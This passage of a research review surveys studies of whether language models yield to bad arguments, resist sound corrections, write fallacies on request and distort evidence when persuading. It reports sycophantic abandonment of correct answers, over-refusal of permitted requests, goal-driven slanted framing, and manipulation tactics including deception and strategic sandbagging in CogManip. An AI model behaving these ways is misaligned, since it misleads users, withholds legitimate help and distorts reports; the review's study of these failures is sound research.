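The researchers then trained each model on 400 examples in which it had abandoned a correct answer, and kept another 100 for testing. GPT-4o mini's robustness rose from 60.1% to 98.6%, but instructing the model to maintain correct answers had already raised its robustness to 95.0%. Llama 3.3 70B's robustness rose only from 13.1% to 13.7% with training, but to 39.2% with the instruction. Since the persuader was always wrong, these tests don't show whether the improved models would still be persuaded by a good argument.

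### Claims that models had called certain

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five basic claims: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on and that people normally keep even when they can't answer an objection to it.

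The researchers used four kinds of pressure:

- They questioned whether the model could know anything, since it had learned everything from training data.
- They appealed to friendship and trust.
- They turned the model's earlier concessions against it.
- They criticized its way of arguing, for instance as a habit of conceding a point and then finding a graceful exit.

None of this is evidence about the shape of the Earth or the sum of 2 and 2, so the study comes closer than LoFa to testing how models respond to bad arguments without false evidence. Much of the pressure, however, was social.

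The first round tested eight models from October 2025 or earlier. All of them initially rejected the opposite view in terms such as "absolutely incorrect", but eventually gave up their own claims or suspended judgement, usually after three to eight turns. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends should trust each other. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 said that the Earth was flat after the researchers pointed out that the models couldn't personally verify their scientific sources.

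In February 2026, the researchers tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Some resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked before, pointing out contradictions and rejecting the user's premises even when the user threatened to end the conversation.

But the researchers eventually got every newer model to give in too. The models typically first conceded the abstract point that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data, then applied this to the claim in question, and finally abandoned the claim. The most resistant models gave in only after the researchers criticized how the models were arguing.

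These results show that the models can fail, but not how often. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once. A model with a 20% chance of giving way in each run would fail this test about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and the published chart would mark that failure the same way as the failure of a model that always gives way. The paper also describes the procedure in two different ways. In one, every conversation runs for 20 fixed turns, while in the other, the conversation adapts to the model and stops when the model gives way. This makes it hard to compare how long different models held out.

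The chart also counts suspending judgement as giving way. It puts the plainly wrong answer that the Earth is flat in the same category as the answer that nothing can be certain, including the Earth's shape. The latter rests on a sceptical argument that philosophers still take seriously.

Some models may only have been playing along. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and didn't count replies that openly did so, but a model can pretend without saying so. People might also play along with a friend who insisted that the Earth was flat, but the researchers didn't test people for comparison.

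## Can a model resist bad arguments without becoming stubborn?

Most tests of resistance, such as LoFa, present arguments only for wrong answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

A model trained only to hold its ground would be a poor assistant. Suppose it gives a nurse the wrong maximum dose of a drug, and the nurse corrects it by quoting the manufacturer's leaflet. The model should change its answer, but it may repeat the wrong dose.

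### Testing in both directions

In a fairer test, researchers first ask the model a question with no argument attached. If it answers correctly, they give it misleading arguments for a wrong answer. If it answers incorrectly, they give it sound arguments for the right one. Then they ask the question again.

Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly at the start.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy | Margin |
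|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 0 |
| Pliable | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40% | 0 |
| Discerning | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 90% | 80 |

The margin is the percentage of wrong answers corrected minus the percentage of right answers lost. It is zero for both the stubborn and the pliable model, because neither responds differently to good and bad arguments. A model that changed its answer at random would also have a margin of zero.

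Final accuracy is a less reliable guide, because it depends on how many answers the model had right at the start. If all three models had started with 95 right answers, the stubborn one would have finished at 95% and the discerning one at 90%.

Even a positive margin doesn't prove that a model weighed the arguments. Models may have lower confidence in their wrong answers and so give them up more easily, whatever the user writes.

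### Three rounds of persuasion

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-way test, DuET-PD, of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and seven small open models, all from 2024 or earlier. The test used 650 hard multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and 472 on safety, where the right answer is the harmless one.

Each persuasive message began by stating the answer it promoted. The simplest of the seven techniques, repetition, added nothing else. Each of the other six added evidence, a logical argument, an expert's endorsement, an institution's endorsement, a hopeful appeal or a frightening one. The researchers sent three messages and repeated the question after each, but left these checks out of the conversation shown to the model.

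GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the knowledge questions correctly at first and 27.32% after three misleading messages. Tan and colleagues describe the second figure as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct answer, but it is a percentage of all the questions, including those GPT-4o got wrong at the start. GPT-4o kept about 49% of its initially correct answers (27.32 / 55.85) and gave up about 51%. It accepted 85% of corrections, which is 34 points higher than the share of correct answers it gave up.

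Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99% of corrections but also gave up 97% of its right answers, a difference of only 2 points. Its record on corrections therefore mostly shows that it agreed with almost anything, rather than the trade-off Tan and colleagues see, in which more capable models become less adaptable.

On the safety questions, GPT-4o gave up only 12% of its right answers, but it also accepted only 26% of corrections. Five of the seven open models were easier to talk out of a safe answer than into one.

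Messages that added evidence persuaded the two GPT models more often than repetition did, whether the answer they supported was right or wrong. With evidence, the models accepted 86% of corrections, up from 78%, but also gave up 41% of their right answers, up from 32%. The gap between the two rates stayed at about 45 points.

The models may have had little basis for telling corrective messages from misleading ones. On a question about which variables a functional analysis of behaviour aims to identify, a message for the right answer, "controlling", quotes a renowned psychologist called Dr. Jane Smith, and a message for the wrong answer, "dependent", quotes a renowned psychologist called Dr. John Smith. Both psychologists look invented. GPT-4o mini, which wrote most of the messages, was told to be as convincing as possible in both directions, so the corrective messages support true answers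 but aren't always sound arguments.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is correct. By that standard, a model could reasonably distrust both Smiths, but DuET-PD would count its distrust of Jane as stubbornness.

### A user's rebuttal and a side-by-side choice

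Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, used real disagreements between models instead of persuasive arguments written for the test. They collected answers and reasoning from several models on the same multiple-choice questions, then used one model's answer to challenge another's. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. In roughly half the pairs, the challenged model was originally right.

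In the conversational version, the model answered first, and the user then presented the rival answer with its full reasoning. In the judging version, the model saw both answers side by side in a new prompt and had to say which was more accurate.

Seven of the eight models chose the rival answer more often when a user presented it as a rebuttal than when they acted as judges. Llama 3.3 70B chose it 86.0% of the time in conversation and 56.5% as a judge, and GPT-4.1 chose it 36.2% of the time in conversation and 26.5% as a judge. GPT-4o mini chose it less often in conversation (37.6%) than as a judge (46.1%).

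Kim and Khashabi also varied the wording of the rebuttal. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| What the model saw | Rival answer adopted (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 43.6 | 24.6 |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 56.1 | 21.1 |
| Rebuttal with half the reasoning | 43.3 | 17.6 |
| Request to assess an answer given without reasoning | 24.1 | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8 | 22.0 |
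| A short, casual objection to one point | 48.6 | 20.8 |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5 | 17.1 |

The flat assertion persuaded models far more often than a page of reasoning did. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style. Casualness alone can't be the reason, since "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" is just as casual and worked much less often. A model might also read the assertion's "should be" as an instruction about what to write. Another possible reason is that the formal rebuttals, unlike the flat assertion, told the model to consider its own earlier analysis.

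Although the assertion contained no argument, it led models to give up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by a margin of 17 points. Full reasoning raised that margin by only four more points, so most of the apparent discernment seems to come from how firmly models hold their right answers.

The quality of the reasoning did matter somewhat. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash give each side of 319 exchanges a score out of 25. On average, successful rebuttals scored 0.89 points higher than the original answer, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.58 points lower.

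### Why does a rebuttal work better?

Both versions contained the same reasoning, so the models can't have given in more often in conversation because they were unable to evaluate it. Sycophancy is the obvious explanation, but a model might also treat whatever appears in the conversation as new evidence and give it too much weight.

Shapira and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They took questions that the models could answer, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed apparently reliable sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

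The researchers then told the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, though a model that was trying to please the user should have resisted the claim more when only the grader would see its answer.

This is evidence against the idea that models seek approval afresh in each conversation. But training on human ratings could still have taught them to defer, and that habit might persist without an audience. In both versions, the model was also told that only factual correctness would count towards its score, which may have weakened any incentive to please. The user still had some special influence, because models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

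### Models as legal decision-makers

A judge is supposed to listen to advocates, and in a hard case there may be no agreed right answer to check the verdict against. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied how persuadable models are as judges, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in every case. The study tested 20 set-ups of models from 2025, including some that used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

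Four models of unequal skill, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for both sides. The judge received the facts and one argument from each side, by different advocates assigned at random. For two advocates who met in n trials and won w₁ and w₂ of them,

persuadability = |w₁ − w₂| / 2n

If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time and the score would be near 0. If one advocate won 75 of 100 trials, the score would be 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum score is 0.5.

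Average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. In the most lopsided pairings, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

It is hard to tell how much of this is excessive. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, and the graduates agreed with each other on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it last. So the model judges were probably responding to something the graduates didn't value.

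A low persuadability score can mean that a judge has firm views or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, 58% of its verdicts changed, which is no more consistent than tossing a coin. It also changed its decision in 82% of trials when it was given only the argument against that decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much more like a judge with firm views. Reversing the order changed only 11% of its verdicts, and a one-sided argument changed between 7% and 11% of them.

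The one-sided trials also showed that a model can respond differently to an argument when it comes up in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its decision 11% of the time when a fresh prompt included the opposing argument, and 55% of the time when a user made the same kind of argument in reply to its decision. For GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, the rate was slightly lower in conversation (11%) than with a fresh prompt (17%).

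### Training models to do both

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, developed an early training method for this. Two small models discuss a trivia question, and at each turn a program generates several possible replies, some from a model told to be receptive and some from one told to resist. This produces a tree of possible conversations. Each reply then receives a score:

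score = 1 if the reply gives the right answer, otherwise 0, plus the scores of the replies that branch from it

A reply that says only "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads the conversation back to the right answer. Training makes the higher-scoring of two replies more likely. It uses a balance of examples in which the model should resist an argument and examples in which it should accept one.

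The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on prepared conversations. The table gives percentages.

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.52 | 61.50 | 58.01 |
| Acceptance only | 41.69 | 66.21 | 53.95 |
| Resistance only | 50.72 | 13.67 | 32.19 |
| Both | 80.41 | 68.72 | 74.56 |

Training for resistance alone left the model almost unable to accept corrections, and didn't even help it keep right answers. In a related test, some resistance-trained models refused to answer questions at all. In one conversation, a resistance-trained model denied that Martin Peters had scored in the 1966 World Cup final and invented an own goal to explain the score.

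Balanced training also made answer order matter less when the 70B model discussed trivia questions with a weaker model. Before training, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the 70B model answered first, because it was then also the first to respond to the other's answer, and the weaker model often persuaded it to abandon its own. Training removed most of this gap.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied what made a balanced 8B model switch answers. They could predict about 96% of its decisions from only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference, which should protect the model against bluster. But the model seems to base its decision on which answer is more plausible, with little weight given to the argument, so it might still reject a sound argument for a surprising truth.

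Tan and colleagues built on this work with direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B only to refute misleading messages, and another, called Holistic, to accept corrections as well. They also tried prompting the original model to be cautious but accept correct information. The table gives results after three messages, as percentages of the answers that were initially right or wrong.

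| Version | Knowledge: right answers lost | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers lost | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.65 | 98.74 | 94.16 | 71.65 |
| Cautious prompt | 94.77 | 98.60 | 81.05 | 87.34 |
| Resistance only | 6.57 | 14.35 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| Holistic | 73.54 | 89.44 | 13.98 | 70.33 |

Holistic training worked well on safety questions, where the margin rose from −23 to 56 points. On knowledge questions the margin rose only from 2 to 16, and the model still lost nearly three-quarters of its right answers. The safety questions may have offered a shortcut that knowledge questions don't, because a model can do well on them by learning to prefer the harmless answer whatever the argument. Consistent with this, accuracy on the safety questions before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89%.

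In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) made the two kinds of message easier to tell apart. When the model's answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" without giving a reason. When the model's answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right one.

One study trained four small open models on four datasets each. Training the models to resist pressure reduced unsupported yielding in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, but in 9 of those 12 the models also became less willing to update on evidence in at least one of the two wordings used to present it. Some of these losses were only a point or two. The largest was for Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, where unsupported yielding fell by 33 points and warranted updating fell by about 50. Training for both resistance and warranted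 updating helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations the models still didn't improve at both.

Some newer models may face the same trade-off. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the prompt presented the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. So Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the true suggestions from these sources, even if it rejected every false one. System prompts that warned models about deferring to users also made them less likely to accept information from reliable sources.

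Yielding to users and accepting valid corrections partly depend on the same components. In each of two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, or internal numbers, that supported yielding to users, and set them to zero. The models then yielded less and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Ma and colleagues found similar overlap and tried to adjust the models' internal activity to change one behaviour without affecting the other. On one dataset, this raised the number of settings that improved updating without increasing unsupported yielding, but only from 5 to 10 out of 36.

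## Do models use fallacies and distortion when they argue or persuade?

Most of the tests so far presented models with bad arguments. Models can also argue badly themselves, whether by accident, because a user asked them to, or because they have a goal to promote. The evidence on accidental fallacies is old and relies on another model's judgement. Newer and larger studies show that many models will write a fallacy on request, and that models with a goal to promote often distort the evidence, sometimes without stating anything false.

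### Fallacies that nobody asked for

In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) asked several models for short arguments on 100 topics and had GPT-4 check each argument for fallacies. GPT-4 found them in 21% of the arguments from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), 38% of those from Mistral 7B and 55% of those from Llama 2 7B. False causes and hasty generalizations were especially common. The paper's example of a false cause is "I've never had the flu because I take my vitamins every day."

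The researchers then added a definition of fallacies, two examples and an instruction not to commit one to the prompt. The rates fell to 14% for ChatGPT, 18% for Mistral and 21% for Llama 2.

These models date from 2023, and the figures depend on how often GPT-4 was wrong. If GPT-4 has a recall of r and a false-alarm rate of f, and reports a fallacy rate of p, the true rate t is

t = (p − f) / (r − f)

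If GPT-4 caught 95% of fallacious arguments and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, the true rate of fallacies would be about 47% for Llama 2 but only about 1% for ChatGPT. Mouchel and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with GPT-4's verdicts and concluded that it was reliable, but people who see a verdict before they judge may be inclined to accept it.

The short length of the arguments may also have raised the fallacy rates. The arguments were roughly 5 to 20 words long, which left little room for evidence, and the researchers treated missing evidence as a sign of a fallacy.

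Mouchel and colleagues also trained Llama 2 and Mistral to commit fewer fallacies:

1. The model learns to write arguments from a set of 1,968 examples.
2. For each example, ChatGPT writes four fallacious arguments on the same topic. It uses 13 types of fallacy, in the proportions found in LOGIC.
3. Training makes the original argument more likely and the fallacious ones less likely.
4. During the same training, a small classifier attached to the model has to say which fallacy each argument contains, if any.

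Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. Here it has two parts:

L = L_preference + λ L_classification

L_classification = −[w₀ log P(no fallacy | original argument) + wₖ log P(fallacy k | fallacious argument)]

The first part covers the third step, and the second covers the fourth. The weight wₖ is the share of training fallacies of type k, so mistakes about common fallacies count more. λ sets how much the classification counts overall.

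The fallacy rate fell from 34.5% to 17% for Llama 2 and from 32.5% to 19.5% for Mistral, compared with models that had gone through only the first step. But the warning alone had lowered the rate to 21% for Llama 2 and 18% for Mistral without any training. The training may therefore add little to a good prompt, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of topics.

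We found no comparable count for newer models. The closest substitute is *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which tested 38 models on logic problems and compared their wrong answers with the mistakes a psychological theory predicts people will make. These mistakes tended to make up a larger share of the errors in stronger models, though the correlation was modest (0.36).

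A stronger model can commit fewer fallacies even when a larger share of its errors are human-like. For example, if a weak model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and a quarter of its errors are human-like, it commits 10 human-like fallacies. If a strong model gets 10 wrong and half of its errors are human-like, it commits 5. The errors a strong model still makes may be harder to spot, because people are prone to the same ones.

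Newer models may at least overstate their case less. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five leading models with human contributions to *New York Times* debates. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human ones. The models' supporting points were also more general and more hedged. Hedged claims need less evidence, so hedging should reduce hasty generalization, but not false causes or straw men.

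### Fallacies on request

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models from 2026 to deflect attention from 80 claims. The claims were true (Argentina won the 2022 World Cup), contested (the United States should abolish the Electoral College) or false (the Earth is flat). Most requests were for whataboutism (answering a charge by pointing to some other wrongdoing), an ad hominem or a red herring. The stated purpose also varied, and a few requests named no fallacy.

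This produced 23,990 outputs, which two other models judged. The table gives percentages of each model's outputs.

| Model | Refused | Named the fallacy it committed | Complied with no label or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3 | 51.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3 | 19.3 | 79.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1 | 31.4 | 68.9 |

Claude also surrounded about a quarter of its outputs with disclaimers that weakened the deflection.

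For the two models that refused, refusal depended largely on the user's stated purpose. When the user said they intended to manipulate people, GPT-5.5 refused 99.9% of the time and Claude 66.2%. When the user wanted examples for teaching, GPT-5.5 never refused and Claude refused 0.6% of the time.

The claim itself mattered much less. Averaged over the four models, refusal rates for individual claims ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%. That average understates the effect because DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused, so the range for Claude and GPT-5.5 together must have been about twice as wide. Claude refused more often when the claim was true (54.3%) than when it was contested (38.7%), and in eight replies it said it was declining because the claim was true.

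A model can reasonably consider the purpose of a request. Teachers need examples of fallacies, and the models labelled between 89% and 99% of the fallacies they were asked to write for teaching. But a model can't verify the purpose, and anyone can delete a label before posting the text.

The labels are also weak evidence that models disclose what they are doing, because most of the requests named a fallacy and a model could repeat the name. When the request asked for a deflection without naming a fallacy, the share of outputs with no label or disclaimer rose from 9.1% to 48.9% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.4% to 98.7% for Grok. Claude refused more often instead.

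Claude and GPT-5.5 probably wrote the requested fallacy nearly every time they complied. Kanke reports that when they complied, they swapped it for another about half the time, but that calculation probably counted refusals as mismatches. Claude's output matched the requested fallacy 52.7% of the time, and by Kanke's refusal rates, it complied with about 52.6% of those requests. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 42.2% and 41.8%.

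The two judges agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a model had refused. No person checked their verdicts, and Kanke treats the finer categories, such as disclaimers, as provisional.

Models can also make an existing fallacy harder to spot. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had models add emotional language to fallacious arguments without changing the reasoning. One of the arguments was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. The emotional version includes an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them dart around the room.

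People then judged 1,000 arguments, 200 of them in their original form. With the emotional language, their accuracy in judging whether an argument was fallacious fell by 5.5%, and their F1 score for naming the fallacy fell by 14.5%. Both figures are relative, so a 5.5% fall could be from 80% to about 76%. People did worse when they perceived fear or sadness in an argument than when they perceived enjoyment.

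The emotional arguments were only slightly more convincing than the originals. Some of the drop in detection may also have come from changes to the fallacies themselves, because the models preserved the original fallacy only 89% of the time in an earlier check. The researchers used the better models for the main study, which should have reduced this problem.

### Misleading with true facts

A writer can mislead people without a fallacy or a false statement, for instance by opening with the benefits and playing down the risks. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether models do this when serving an institution's goal. It used 160 imaginary decisions in fields such as finance, healthcare and education. Each came with three facts for the choice and three against it, and the model had to take all six as true.

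Each model summarized the facts twice for the person making the decision, once with a neutral instruction and once playing an employee of an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as higher enrolment. The second instruction gave the goal but didn't tell the model to mislead anyone.

Giannouris and colleagues compared the two summaries in five ways:

- Selection is the share of favourable facts included minus the share of adverse ones.
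- Emphasis is how much more of the text deals with favourable facts than with adverse ones.
- Ordering is how often a favourable fact comes before an adverse one.
- Specificity is the share of the original numbers that the summary leaves out.
- Framing gives each fact 1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal, and averages the results.

Each final score is the change from the neutral summary to the one written with a goal, so zero means that the goal made no difference. For example, three favourable and three adverse facts make nine pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact. If the favourable fact comes first in five pairs in the neutral summary and in seven in the summary written with a goal, the ordering score is 2/9, or 0.22.

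The study covered 12 versions of models. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Selection | Emphasis | Ordering | Specificity | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 with reasoning | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The models rarely left out unfavourable facts. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest selection score, shifted the balance by only about one fact in every eleven summaries. The goal mostly changed the wording, so that a cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", for instance. It also led most models to put favourable facts earlier. Reasoning increased average distortion in DeepSeek V4 and two of the three Qwen3 models, but reduced it in the largest Qwen3 model.

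Whether this is bad faith depends partly on what the reader expects. Readers expect an advertisement to put its best points first, but these summaries were meant to help someone decide, so a reader would expect them to be balanced. A summary that looks balanced while steering the reader towards the institution's goal comes close to bad faith. However, the scores measure the text, not readers' decisions, and a careful reader who had all six facts might still have decided sensibly.

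### Doubling down and subtler manipulation

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 15 kinds of manipulation. One of these is doubling down, which means continuing to defend a claim after being shown that it is wrong. Each model advised a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a product or planning a career, and a hidden instruction gave the model its main objective. GPT-4o played the user and scored each four-turn conversation from 0 to 10 for every kind of manipulation.

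GPT-4o found no doubling down or outright denial of facts in any of the 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues suggest that training strongly penalizes such confrontational behaviour. Another possibility is that the models seldom had the chance to double down, because the simulated user asked questions and raised doubts but may rarely have caught a model in an error. A direct test would plant an error in the model's argument, have the user prove it wrong, and check whether the model admitted the mistake, repeated the claim or changed it without saying so.

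The models scored higher on subtler tactics. Flattering feedback, tactical deception and "strategic sandbagging", a form of feigned weakness, each averaged more than 3 out of 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest totals, averaging above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite having similar general ability, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

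Models rarely used fabrication or false claims of authority, but the user's resistance fell steeply when they did. This result should be treated with caution because GPT-4o judged both the manipulation and the resistance from the same conversations. It could also read the models' private reasoning, which a real user wouldn't see.

Users resisted more in conversations that scored higher for sandbagging, the opposite of what one would expect from successful manipulation. GPT-4o may sometimes have mislabeled ordinary modesty as sandbagging.

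### More persuasive and less accurate

In the largest study of persuasion by chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models, the newest from early 2025. The models argued for assigned positions on a politically balanced list of 707 issues, so the averages don't show whether they argued less honestly for one political side. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings after the conversation with those of people no model had tried to persuade.

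Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective.

Additional training for persuasion raised models' persuasive effect by up to 51%. In the most successful method, a second model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and the program sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

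Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% with other strategies.

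The table compares the average set-up with one that combined the most persuasive choices of model, prompt and training.

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The average set-up therefore produced about one inaccurate claim per conversation (5.6 × 0.16), and the most persuasive one produced nearly seven (22.5 × 0.30).

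The false claims probably didn't cause the extra persuasion. When the total number of claims was held constant, conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive. In one experiment, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than without that instruction. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model asked for more and more facts starts to run out of true ones.

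*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the idea that making more claims is more persuasive. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted its output, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than expert humans. Across the experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

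A long list of claims isn't a fallacy in itself, since more good evidence should change someone's mind more. But few people can check 37 claims during a conversation, so most can't tell how much of the evidence is good.

A fact-heavy approach doesn't make every model more persuasive. In an August 2025 experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 gained less than two points each. On immigration, the only issue with a direct comparison, the models were still more persuasive than a campaign video, raising support by 20.3 points on average compared with 13.5 for the video.

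People also distort the truth when they try to persuade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), model persuaders made false statements in 51% of their conversations and human persuaders in 49%. Models used true but misleading statements more often, in 37% of conversations compared with 25% for people. These statements almost always appeared alongside false ones. In JANUS, by contrast, models summarized a fixed set of facts and could mislead through presentation alone. Judges agreed poorly about which statements were misleading, so the difference between models and people is less certain than it appears.

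### Answering a character attack

In one respect, models argue more cleanly than politicians. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) draws on 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character. Five models wrote their own replies to the same attacks, first as an unnamed debater and then as the candidate who had been attacked.

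The researchers sorted the replies into three groups. A rebuttal gives evidence that the accusation is false, an undercutter denies that the accusation supports the conclusion, and a counterattack targets the accuser's character. When Donald Trump said that Hillary Clinton lacked the stamina to be president, she could have rebutted this by pointing to her travels as Secretary of State, or counterattacked by calling him a liar.

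| Who replied | Rebuttal (%) | Undercutter (%) | Counterattack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59 | 9 | 32 |
| Models as unnamed debaters, average | 67 | 18 | 15 |
| Models as the candidate, average | 76 | 7 | 17 |

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. As the candidate, GPT-4.1 mini counterattacked 2% of the time, GPT-5.1 13%, Grok 4.1 25% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 26%. The human figure is based on only 97 replies and has a margin of error of about 9 points, so Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro may not differ from the politicians.

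Gajewska and colleagues see the models' restraint as a lack of skill. They describe the acceptance of an argument A by speaker X with a formula:

Accept(A) = LogicalStatus(A) × Ethos(X)

Ethos(X) is 1 if the audience finds speaker X credible and 0 if it doesn't. An attack that lowers it to 0 defeats all of X's arguments, however logical they are. A debater who never counterattacks therefore gives up an effective move. The researchers blame safety training for the lack of counterattacks, and add that when the models did counterattack, they often became abusive.

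The formula may describe how audiences react, but it doesn't show that they are right to react that way. Trump's honesty has little bearing on Clinton's stamina, because voters can look at her record. His honesty would matter if he claimed to have seen her collapse in private, since voters would then have to take his word for it. Character can also be a fair issue when voters are choosing a president. So some counterattacks are relevant criticism, while others only change the subject.

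Answering the accusation with evidence is usually the better habit for an assistant meant to help people find the truth, but it is a flaw in a simulation of a political debate because the simulated candidates will be more polite than real ones. The study counts how often each type of reply occurs. It doesn't measure whether the replies were justified or persuaded anyone, so it can't show that the politicians argued better.

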